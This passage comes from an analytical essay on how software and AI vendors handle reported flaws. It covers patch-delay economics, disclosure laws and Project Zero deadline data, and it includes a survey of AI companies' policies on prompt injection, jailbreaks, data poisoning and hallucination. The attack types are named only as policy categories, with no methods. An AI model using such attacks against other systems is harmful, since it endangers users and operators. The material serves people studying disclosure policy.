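The reply is convincing for flaws like this. The vendor already has a rule against leaking data, so nobody needs a model card to show that something went wrong. An attack that works only once in 50 attempts is still serious, because the attacker can keep trying. The model itself may be hard to fix, but an engineer can often limit the damage without changing it, for instance by cutting off its access to customer records or requiring a person to approve each email it sends.

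Vendors seem to accept this reasoning. Policies that described an AI problem by the security goal it violated, such as unauthorised access to data, counted it as in scope 91% of the time. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company, which makes a coding tool, still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. For flaws that expose data, allow unauthorised actions or let someone steal the model itself, the software record is still a reasonable starting point.

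The reply doesn't cover flaws where the harm lies in what the model says, such as invented case law, biased answers and the dangerous dose, which break no security rule. Piao and colleagues report that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation account for 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, though their source relies heavily on news coverage and may overstate the share. They recommend separate channels for tracking such flaws, but don't say that vendors should accept these reports as vulnerabilities. They also observe that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. That comparison fits a user who sets out to write something abusive, but the patient who asked about a dose did nothing wrong, and the chatbot made the error.

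Jailbreaks can fall on either side of the line, and most vendors that mention them exclude them. One of Google's reasons is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reason holds if the result is a rude poem, but it is much weaker if the user wanted help hurting someone else. Whether a flaw qualifies also depends on what the model can access. Microsoft's bounty, as Cattell and colleagues describe it, excluded prompt injections unless they exposed other users' privileged information. An injection that only makes a chatbot produce nonsense would not qualify, but the same technique could qualify once the developer connects the chatbot to a shared mailbox.

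## The view that developers act only on costs they bear, and the case for legal duties

Exclusions like Google's and Microsoft's have technical reasons, but they are also what one would expect from a company that repairs a flaw only when leaving it open would hurt it more than the repair would. If AI developers behave this way, their handling of flaw reports will depend mainly on who loses money, customers or reputation while a flaw stays open, and little on how closely a model resembles ordinary software.

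People who hold this view tend to distrust voluntary promises. They are often more hopeful about law, because a legislature can make delay expensive.

### Why a vendor waits

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a social planner, a role that CERT/CC might fill, decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret after telling the vendor, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor saves money by working more slowly, but users lose money to attacks, which get worse once the vulnerability is published. Because the vendor bears only part of users' losses, it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner can get the patch released sooner by shortening the period of secrecy.

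As an example with invented numbers, suppose that fixing a flaw by day *t* costs the vendor 900/*t* thousand dollars, so a fix by day 30 costs $30,000 and a fix by day 90 costs $10,000. Until the flaw is fixed, users lose $1,000 a day while it is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a share *s* of those losses, perhaps because some users switch to a rival.

With no deadline, the flaw stays secret until the vendor fixes it, and the vendor pays 900/*t* + *st*. Waiting one more day saves it about 900/*t*² and costs it *s*, so it waits until day 30/√*s*, when the two are equal. A 90-day deadline makes each day after day 90 nine times as expensive. In the table, "total cost" means the cost of the fix plus everything users lose, whoever pays.

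| Vendor's share of users' losses | Fix with no deadline | Total cost | Fix with a 90-day deadline | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 30 | 60 | day 30 | 60 |
| 0.25 | day 60 | 75 | day 60 | 75 |
| 0.04 | day 150 | 156 | day 90 | 100 |
| 0.01 | day 300 | 303 | day 100 | 189 |

The deadline has no effect on a vendor that bears a quarter or more of the losses, since it would have fixed the flaw by then anyway. The vendor with a 4% share would otherwise wait until day 150, but it fixes the flaw on day 90 because another day's delay would save it 0.11 and cost it 0.36. For the vendor with a 1% share, that day's delay costs only 0.09, less than it saves, so the vendor misses the deadline by ten days. Users lose as much in those ten days as they did in the first 90.

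A tighter deadline wouldn't help with that last vendor. If the deadline were day 45, the vendor would still fix the flaw on day 100, and users' losses would rise from 180 to 540 because the flaw would be public for 55 days. A fine could work better. If a regulator charged the vendor 0.24 for each day the flaw stayed open, the vendor's daily cost would be 0.25 and it would fix the flaw on day 60, even if nobody had published it. But the regulator would have to know about the flaw and be able to tell whether the vendor had fixed it, which is harder for an AI model than for ordinary software.

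The example assumes that a fix is always available at some price, and that *s* stays the same after publication, although bad press might raise it. It also leaves out patch quality, which vendors often cite when they ask for more time. Arora, Telang and Xu extended their model to cover patch quality and found that longer secrecy doesn't always produce a better patch. In another extension, some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, which lets the planner set a shorter deadline. People who use a hosted chatbot can rarely do much to protect themselves except stop using it.

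### Who pays for a flaw in a model

The developer's share of the losses depends on who is harmed. If a prompt injection lets an attacker read a company's email, the company will probably notice, complain and perhaps cancel its contract. The developer then bears a good part of the loss, and software disclosure data should predict the developer's behavior fairly well.

A jailbreak is different because the user who got the forbidden answer is satisfied. If that user wanted a script for defrauding pensioners, the victims may not be customers who could cancel a subscription. They may not know that a model wrote the message, and a court would struggle to trace it to one developer. When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, each developer can reason that fixing its own model would only send the fraudster to a competitor.

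The dosing chatbot is an intermediate case. It harms its own users, but a patient who feels ill may blame the drug. The fix may also have a continuing drawback that the example leaves out. A model that refuses more medical questions will annoy some paying customers, most of whom would have got a correct answer.

The share of a flaw's harm that falls on the developer can change. For example, the reported suspension of Claude Fable 5 turned a danger to outsiders into an immediate loss for Anthropic. Employees may also care about strangers for reasons unrelated to revenue.

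The last point exposes a weakness in the view. Almost any good deed by a company can be explained afterwards as protecting its reputation, so the view risks fitting any behaviour. It is more useful as a prediction that developers will fix flaws that hurt customers faster than equally serious flaws that hurt outsiders. If a developer regularly fixed flaws that hurt outsiders promptly and without publicity, that would be good evidence against the view.

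### Britain's experiment with device makers

Makers of internet-connected cameras, door locks and baby monitors face similar incentives. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, observe that buyers can't easily see how secure a device is, which has allowed many makers to neglect basic precautions. A hijacked camera may also attack strangers' websites while working normally for its owner.

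On 29 April 2024, Britain became the first country to make vulnerability disclosure compulsory for manufacturers of consumer devices. They must give the public a way to report security problems and say when a reporter can expect to hear back. Retailers share responsibility for the products they stock.

The security company Copper Horse has tracked such policies since 2018 for reports that the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes. Its researchers compile a list of makers from the best-seller pages of retailers around the world, then check each maker's website for a disclosure policy. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the whole series:

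| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers with a policy | 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The share with a policy dipped in 2023 because the sample grew from 332 makers to 446. The sample barely changed the following year, when the law took effect, yet the share rose by 11.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. The number of makers that had a policy and also gave timelines, as the British rules require, rose from 42 to 97. In 2025 the overall share rose by 4.9 points, close to the old pace. The law seems to have produced a one-time increase of perhaps seven points.

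Neve and Rogers are more cautious. They had expected the makers in their original sample to reach about 35% in 2024 anyway, and the larger sample reached almost exactly that figure. But the larger sample started the year well behind, so its catching up still needs an explanation. The law is a plausible one, and several makers name it in their new policies.

The series has no proper comparison group, because a maker in Shenzhen or California may write one policy for every country. Copper Horse also ran a smaller check that comes closer to having one. It picked popular devices at retailers in Britain, the EU and the United States and counted how many of their makers had a policy.

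| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 56% (23 of 41) | 73% (55 of 75) | 86% (70 of 81) |
| The EU | 57% (38 of 67) | 61% (43 of 70) | 77% (58 of 75) |
| The United States | 38% (22 of 58) | 45% (29 of 64) | 78% (35 of 45) |

British and EU shops started with equal shares, and the British share rose above the EU's in the year of the law. Part of that gain came from three shops the researchers added in 2024. At the three British shops they checked in both years, the share rose 13 points to 69%, still higher than in the EU or the United States.

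The American jump in 2025 is odd, since the US had only a voluntary labelling scheme. Some of it may be a side effect of foreign laws, but some occurred because the researchers checked at most 15 makers per shop that year. Best Buy stocked 13 makers with a policy in both years, but its score rose from 57% to 87% because the researchers checked 15 makers instead of 23. The first-year comparison is therefore better evidence that the law worked, though it covers only 11 shops.

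Results also depend heavily on the choice of makers. In Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, a survey of 75 makers of popular connected devices, only 28% lacked an easily found security contact. Copper Horse also follows 48 makers that sell to businesses, and 44 of them had a policy in 2025. It chose that group separately, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the cost argument. Business customers can demand a security contact before they buy and can take a large order elsewhere.

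### Policies on paper

The obvious objection to requiring a policy by law is that companies will publish one and do little else. Copper Horse's reports contain plenty of evidence for this. Casio had no contact for security researchers in 2023. After the law, it put up a page for reporting vulnerabilities, but outsiders couldn't open the form because Casio had set its permissions wrongly. Citizen's policy for a smartwatch covered only the accompanying app. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

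Panesar and colleagues describe what they call "tick-box compliance", in which new policies are in the legal section of a website or can be found only through a search engine. One of their examples is the barbecue maker Weber. According to figures on HackerOne, Weber handled 33% of reports within the platform's recommended times, and the exercise-bike company Peloton handled 11%. Some of those reports may have concerned hardware faults that take a long time to investigate. Even so, a researcher reading either company's policy would have had little idea how slow the response would be.

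Hoover went further and closed one of its apps to new customers on the day the British rules began, citing the law. That may have been sensible for an old product, but it also shows that a company can respond to a duty by withdrawing a product instead of maintaining it.

Even a disclosure policy that exists only on paper can help. A working contact address removes one of the main reasons researchers keep quiet, and a regulator can check for one in minutes. A written promise also gives people who report flaws something to quote if a company ignores them. But Copper Horse counts policies, so its figures can't show whether makers fixed more vulnerabilities or fixed them sooner. If a law required only a disclosure policy from AI developers, the leading companies would probably all comply within a year, but I expect their repair times would change much less.

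### What the law asks of AI developers

Laws on flaws impose two different duties. One is to tell the state when something has gone wrong, and the other is to accept reports from outsiders and act on them. People often confuse the two, as did some of the experts Panesar and colleagues asked about the EU's new rules for digital products.

Those rules are in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of finding out and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reporting platform is running (Markovic, 2026,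 *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

The duties towards outsiders start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to provide a contact address, enforce a coordinated disclosure policy and fix vulnerabilities "without delay", which the Act does not define in days. Companies that fail to comply risk fines or removal from the market. A draft technical standard may weaken these duties, because it would let a customer-service address count as the contact point. Panesar and colleagues say this practice has been disastrous for researchers in the past.

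Whether the Act covers a hosted model depends on how people use it. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, the Act covers software that users install but generally not software that they only access remotely. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a phone app, which is covered, and a web application that people use only in a browser, which normally is not. The Act also covers a remote service if a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer developed it. The Act therefore probably covers the model behind a developer's own chatbot app, but not the same model when people use it only in a browser. If a start-up's app depends on another company's model, the Act probably doesn't cover that model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may issue more guidance on the overlap with the AI Act.

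Even for a covered app, the reporting duty applies only to security problems. The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A prompt injection that stole a user's files could qualify, but the dosing error could not, because no malicious actor was involved.

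The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether people download them or use them online. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, so the dosing flaw could trigger a report, but only after it had badly hurt a patient. The Act places no general duty on developers to answer a researcher who reports the flaw before then.

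A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. They can normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings for no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour and disclosure deadline that software researchers demanded for years. But the code protects only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, and it concerns systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it does not protect a pharmacist who happens to find the dosing flaw.

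California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and also makes no distinction between hosted and downloadable models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a capable model trained with less computation can fall outside the law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow and mostly covers catastrophic harm, stolen models that lead to injury, and loss of control.

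Members of the public can report such incidents to the same office, but the developer doesn't have to reply to them. The largest developers must, however, give employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic danger and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

| | Hosted models | Duty to tell the state | Duty to handle outsiders' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only as part of a covered product | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, since September 2026 | Yes, for security vulnerabilities, from December 2027 |
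| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | No general duty |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes | The same incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Protection for accepted evaluators |
| SB 53 | Yes | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No |

If developers do respond mainly to costs, these laws should make them good at recognising and reporting serious incidents, because they can now be penalised for failing to report them. The laws give developers much less reason to improve how they treat an outsider who reports a harmful answer before anyone has been hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act will come closest to giving them that reason, but it covers security vulnerabilities, which AI developers already have the strongest commercial reasons to fix.

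## Whether publication deadlines make vendors fix faster

An outsider who finds a flaw can threaten to publish it, but can't fine the vendor or cancel a large contract. Disclosure deadlines are based on the idea that this threat makes vendors fix flaws sooner. Researchers have tested the idea on software, though never in a controlled experiment. Their results suggest how much sooner an AI developer might fix a flaw if the person reporting it sets a deadline.

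### Patches before and after publication

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known test. Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who both worked on it, were also among the economists who modelled how a vendor delays fixes because its users bear the losses. The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that hosted the Bugtraq mailing list. CERT/CC usually kept a report secret for up to 45 days, whereas people who wrote to Bugtraq often published flaws without waiting for the vendor. The researchers could therefore compare how vendors handled secret flaws with how they handled public ones.

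The researchers used a survival model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't yet done so. Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the model includes unpatched flaws, but it can also account for other influences such as severity. Vendors were 137% more likely to patch a flaw once it was public, and instant publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports about the same effect, with the daily chance of a patch rising to nearly two and a half times what it was before. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of how open-source projects handle secret fixes, cites the journal version for a 35-day reduction in patch time.

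The 137% is an increase in the daily chance that a vendor patches a flaw, not in the number of flaws patched. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of patching an unpublished flaw on any given day. It will patch 26% of such flaws within 30 days and 84% within 180. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.37%, those shares become 51% and 99%. The vendor would have patched most of the flaws eventually, so publication mainly saves time. If a vendor has no intention of patching, its daily chance is zero, and a 137% increase leaves it at zero.

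Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner and that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. The researchers suggest this was because CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis. Their results were consistent with another public data set.

In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) ran a separate survival analysis on data from US vulnerability databases and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. They also found that vendors patched flaws that exposed or corrupted data sooner than flaws that made a system unavailable.

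### Who chooses to publish

Flaws don't become public at random, which could bias the results in either direction. A researcher may publish because the vendor has ignored several emails. Slow vendors then account for more of the public flaws, which makes publication look less effective than it is. But a researcher may also publish just before a patch is due, as Project Zero did with the Windows vulnerability in January 2015. Publication then seems to cause a patch that the vendor had already scheduled.

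The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the economists' data and plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched. Public flaws lasted longer than private ones, the opposite of what supporters of publication would expect. The blog's author suggests that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. To allow for this, the author fitted a Cox model, a common type of survival model, and concluded that private reports took 35% longer to patch on average than public ones.

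That conclusion appears to be backwards. In a Cox model of patching, a ratio above 1 means patches arrive sooner. The blog's ratios for severe flaws and open-source software are also above 1, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patched both sooner. On this reading, the model implies that vendors patched private reports of typical severity at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003.

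The Shape of Code calls the quality of its own model very poor, and an effect that reverses within three years is not a good reason to reject the published result. Still, the estimate clearly depends on how researchers separate the effect of publication from people's reasons for publishing. The finding that publication speeds up patches is credible, but the figure of 29 days is much less certain.

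### Project Zero's results

Project Zero's data are newer, and its threat to publish is unusually believable because the team has granted only five exceptions in 12 years, according to its policy. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 376 bugs that the team reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors fixed 351 of them and refused to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, eight of them past their deadline.

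| Vendor | Fixed bugs | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 109 |
| All vendors, including others | 346 | 294 | 61 |

Vendors fixed 294 of the 376 reported bugs, or 78%, by day 90. Schoen's overall figure of 84% counts only bugs that vendors eventually fixed. The table is missing five of the 351 fixed bugs, and if vendors fixed all five in time, the share of all reports would be 80%. Another 34 fixes arrived during the 14-day grace period.

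The average time to fix fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so a change in its length can't explain the fall. Schoen suspects that vendors had become used to such deadlines and had learned from one another.

A change in what Project Zero tested may explain more of the fall. About two-thirds of the fall comes from vendors that Schoen groups as "Others", whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen acknowledges that the team may simply have been reporting to different companies. If the mix of reports to Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had stayed as it was in 2019, their combined average would have fallen only from 68 days to 62.

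The share of bugs fixed on time has not improved over the longer record. AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* quotes the team's tally up to 2019, when vendors had fixed 1,224 of 1,434 bugs (85%) within 90 days. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 reports, 493 more than in the earlier tally. Vendors fixed 405 of those 493 (82%) within 90 days.

The team also publishes a log of individual reports made since June 2025, so anyone can calculate a rate that includes the refused and unfixed ones.

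| Reports made | Number | Fixed by day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 78% |
| June to December 2025 | 39 | 62% |
| 2026, at least 90 days old on 3 November | 46 | 80% |

The two recent samples are small, and vendors often fix several bugs in one release, as Adobe did with four on 14 June 2026, so one late release can change the percentage a lot. Of the 13 late fixes in Project Zero's 2025 log, nine came no more than 14 days after the deadline. In Project Zero's 2026 log, six bugs were still open past their deadline in November. Five of those, including two open since 17 March, were in Google's Android and Pixel products, so Project Zero doesn't always get fixes on time even from its own company.

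### Signs that vendors work to the date

These figures don't show how long the same bugs would have taken to fix without a deadline. Project Zero applies its deadline to every vendor, so it has no comparison group. Vendors were also already getting faster before the team existed. *The Sound of Silence* cites a large analysis in which the time to fix vulnerabilities fell between 1998 and 2011. From 2008, vendors in that analysis fixed 80% of vulnerabilities before they became public.

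The timing of individual fixes is better evidence. All 12 of Microsoft's fixes in the 2025 log arrived between day 75 and day 103, and the grace period ended on day 104. Bugs of varying difficulty are unlikely to take such similar times to fix by chance, so Microsoft was probably planning its releases around the deadline. Its two fixes in the 2026 log took 8 and 19 days, so it doesn't always do this.

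Vendors also seem to take longer when the deadline is later. ZDI gives them 120 days, compared with Project Zero's 90. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 ZDI advisories. Among the fixed cases, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Project Zero's average was 61 days.

The comparison is rough because the two programmes report different bugs to a different mix of vendors. ZDI may also count the time until it publishes its advisory, which can come after the patch. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if vendors treat a deadline as a due date. If so, a shorter deadline would bring some fixes forward, and a long one may encourage vendors to wait. Project Zero plans to cut its deadline to 60 days in 2027, which should provide a better test.

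A vendor rushing to meet a deadline may also release a poor fix. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the vulnerability. That study doesn't show that deadlines caused the failures, but counting the fixes released within 90 days includes incomplete ones as successes.

### Writing a fix and shipping it

A deadline can shorten only the stages where a vendor has time to spare. Outsiders usually can't see how long each stage takes, but they can with open-source browsers, whose developers put fixes into public code before releasing them to users. Schoen used the dates of these public fixes to divide the time for 75 bugs into stages.

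| Browser | Bugs | Average days from report to public fix | Average days from public fix to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| WebKit, which Safari uses | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| All three | 75 | 8.8 | 37.3 |

The wait between the public fix and its release made up about four-fifths of the total. Engineering may take up even less of the time than it appears to, because Firefox's developers deliberately hold back security fixes from public code to give attackers less time to study them. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule explains much of its reliance on the grace period, and credits Chrome's speed partly to its frequent releases.

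A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers could remove much of the 37-day wait, though it would still need to test the change. The nine days are a less reliable guide because they come from programmers who could find and correct the faulty code, which the developer of a model often can't do.

Website owners can also update their product for everyone at once, yet they can be very slow to fix flaws. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examined flaws reported through Open Bug Bounty, a community platform that website owners don't have to join. The flaws allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Owners took more than seven months on average to fix them, though the calculation leaves out more than 32,000 flaws with missing dates, so the true average could be quite different. The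 owners didn't have to wait for users to install anything, so many of them probably just gave the reports a low priority.

### Flaws that stayed open after publication

A study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute seems to contradict the economists. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, publishing exploit code before a patch existed did not make companies hurry to fix the flaw. Attackers gained an average head start of 47 days, and companies' security teams took longer to deal with the flaw even after the patch came out.

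The result is less of a contradiction than it appears. Security teams install patches that a vendor has already written, so their delays are weak evidence of whether publication made the vendor write one sooner. The study also concerned working exploit code, which a reporter can leave out when publishing a description of a flaw. It included only vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, so it missed any that a vendor fixed in time to prevent attacks. The researchers also warn that published code may simply help defenders detect attacks that were already happening.

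The 47 days still matter as an estimate of what users may lose when a reporter publishes before a patch is ready. A deadline helps most when it gets the vendor to act before the date. If the vendor misses the date, the reporter has to either publish and expose users, or wait and make the next threat to publish less believable.

In other studies, many vendors were slow to fix flaws even after publication. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports about Python packages. Developers addressed 41% of the vulnerabilities only after they became public, with a median delay of two months. The paper also cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities, in which more than a quarter were still unpatched 30 days after publication. The economists found that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones in the early 2000s, but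 a package maintained by one volunteer may have nobody free to write a fix, even when the flaw is public.

Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen (2020) provide the most direct evidence about vendors that don't respond, in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*. They searched a public database of 36,191 exploits for entries that mentioned contacting or disclosing to someone, and read the 4,867 matches by hand. Many entries included a log of the researcher's dealings with the vendor. Vendors commonly neither replied nor released a patch, even after several emails and phone calls. In many cases, the vendor still released no patch after the researcher published working exploit code.

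Some vendors explained themselves, saying that the product was too old to support, that the problem was trivial, that it wasn't a vulnerability, or that they had no time. One said the reported behaviour was a deliberate design decision that customers wanted. AI vendors give a similar reason when they reject reports by saying the model is behaving as expected. A publication date is unlikely to persuade a company to fix something it doesn't consider a flaw.

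Ruohonen and colleagues could calculate reply times for only 540 cases. Vendors in those cases replied fairly quickly, with a median of one day and a mean of eight, but the figures exclude vendors that never replied. The sample also can't be used to estimate a fix rate, because it contains only flaws whose finders published an exploit, and people may be more likely to do that when private contact fails. It does show that some vendors don't act even after exploit code is published.

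### Reporters with less influence

Schoen warns that Project Zero's reports may be outliers, because vendors trust them and know that the team will publish. If vendors respond mainly to the threat of publication, another reporter can get similar results by setting a deadline and keeping to it, but an unknown reporter who copies the 90-day rule will gain much less if vendors respond mainly to trust.

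Linux kernel developers receive reports from very different sources, which allows a rough comparison. They fixed 24 of Project Zero's 25 bugs in the table within 90 days. Syzbot, an automated system that tests the kernel, made 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days, according to Lbath and colleagues. Project Zero's figure leaves out unfixed bugs, and many of syzbot's reports are probably less serious, so the reporter's reputation can't explain the whole gap. But a developer with thousands of reports has to choose where to start, and will naturally choose a report from a team that is usually right.

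Chrome's figures suggest a smaller difference. Chrome took an average of 30 days to release fixes for bugs that Project Zero reported, while Lbath and colleagues found a median of 50 days for all external reports between 2020 and 2023. Google employs both Chrome's developers and Project Zero's researchers, though Schoen says Project Zero follows the same procedures as outsiders.

Lbath and colleagues also compared programmes by how they send reports. Outside developers fixed 58% to 94% of the findings from programmes that checked and selected them before reporting, compared with 5% to 26% from programmes that sent reports in bulk. FuzzingBrain, an AI system much less well known than Project Zero, was at the low end of the first group. Developers had fixed 36 of its 62 reported vulnerabilities. The programmes differed in their targets and the severity of their findings, so careful selection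 may not be the only cause.

If an unknown person sends a large software company a well-documented report with a 90-day deadline, a 40% to 70% chance of a fix by that date seems a reasonable guess. Project Zero's 78% is probably too high for this case, and the rates for bulk reports are probably too low. The person might do better by going through CERT/CC, since vendors were slower with flaws it hadn't handled. These figures assume that the company accepts the flaw as a vulnerability, which is the first obstacle for many flaws in AI models.

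## Whether AI developers accept and answer reports

A company rarely disputes that it has a problem when it receives proof that strangers can read its customers' data, but if it receives proof that its chatbot gave a bad answer, it may reply that chatbots sometimes make mistakes and close the report. A disclosure deadline has little effect once the report is closed, so a forecast for AI developers has to start with which reports they accept.

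### What 264 AI companies promised

Piao and colleagues made the first systematic survey of AI companies' disclosure policies. They took companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, including foundation models, code assistants and data-science platforms. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Huawei. They left out consultancies and companies that had only added a chatbot to their website.

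For each company, the researchers searched bounty platforms, search engines, the company's own site and its security.txt file, where websites typically list a security contact. They found 168 policies, some with only an email address and a few lines of text. They coded every passage about AI by hand. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

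The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96 companies, 36% of the sample. A few may have had one that was hard to find, but anyone reporting a flaw would have had the same trouble. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Across the sample, 40% of companies ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Gartner's lists favour established products, so the figures for small AI companies are probably worse.

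Just 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though nearly half of model providers did. Those policies were also more complete in other ways:

| Share of policies with | Policies that mention AI | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of when the vendor will respond | 65% | 31% |
| A safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| A list of products in scope | 88% | 49% |
| Rules of engagement for testing | 73% | 39% |

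Writing about AI probably didn't cause these differences, since a company with an experienced security team is more likely both to have a thorough policy and to have considered AI. The right-hand column also includes 21 companies that published little more than an email address. Even if none of them made either promise, excluding them would raise the safe harbour figure only to about 22% and the response figure to about 38%, so most of the gap would remain.

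Of all 264 companies, including those with no policy, only about a fifth offered a safe harbour, and about a quarter said anything about when they would respond. Some gave a specific time, such as 90 days, but others promised only to reply as soon as possible.

### Which flaws count

The 48 policies contained 140 statements, each placing one kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. Piao and colleagues give slightly different percentages in different passages, so the shares below come from their raw counts.

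| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data or functions | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |
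| All 18 kinds, including those not listed | 94 | 46 | 67% |

These shares leave out every company that didn't mention the flaw. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection, which is 71% of those that took a position but less than 4% of the companies in the sample. The counts are also so small that the share accepting hallucination reports would double if one company switched from rejecting them to accepting them.

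The ranking fits the view that developers act on flaws that hurt their own business. Copying a model takes something valuable from its developer, and Google explained in its policy that models often contain sensitive intellectual property. Invented facts mostly hurt the people who rely on them. Comparing prompt injection with jailbreaks is more informative because neither has a complete fix, so companies that rejected only flaws they couldn't repair would treat the two alike. Instead, they accept reports of prompt injection far more often, probably because it lets an outsider harm a paying customer, whereas the person who uses a jailbreak wanted the forbidden answer. But prompt injection also more often breaks a recognised security rule, so harm to the business may not be the only reason.

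Companies that excluded AI flaws mostly cited too little impact, expected behaviour or poor reproducibility, but four accepted the risk, which they considered low. GitHub, for example, called it a trade-off between security and usability.

A reporter can sometimes overcome an objection about impact or reproducibility with better evidence. The person reporting the dosing chatbot could show that it gave dangerous answers to 46 of 200 questions, which should satisfy a company that wants a repeatable problem. But better evidence won't persuade a company whose programme excludes that kind of harm. Asana excluded bugs with no measurable *security* impact, and poisoning a patient isn't a security impact. Amazon likewise described hallucinations as possibly a matter of responsible AI use, with no clear effect on an application's security.

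Once an AI flaw is in scope, companies seem to treat it much like any other flaw. Of 33 bounty programmes that published prices for AI flaws, 20 used their ordinary price list. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a traditional vulnerability.

### Supporters, silence and refusals

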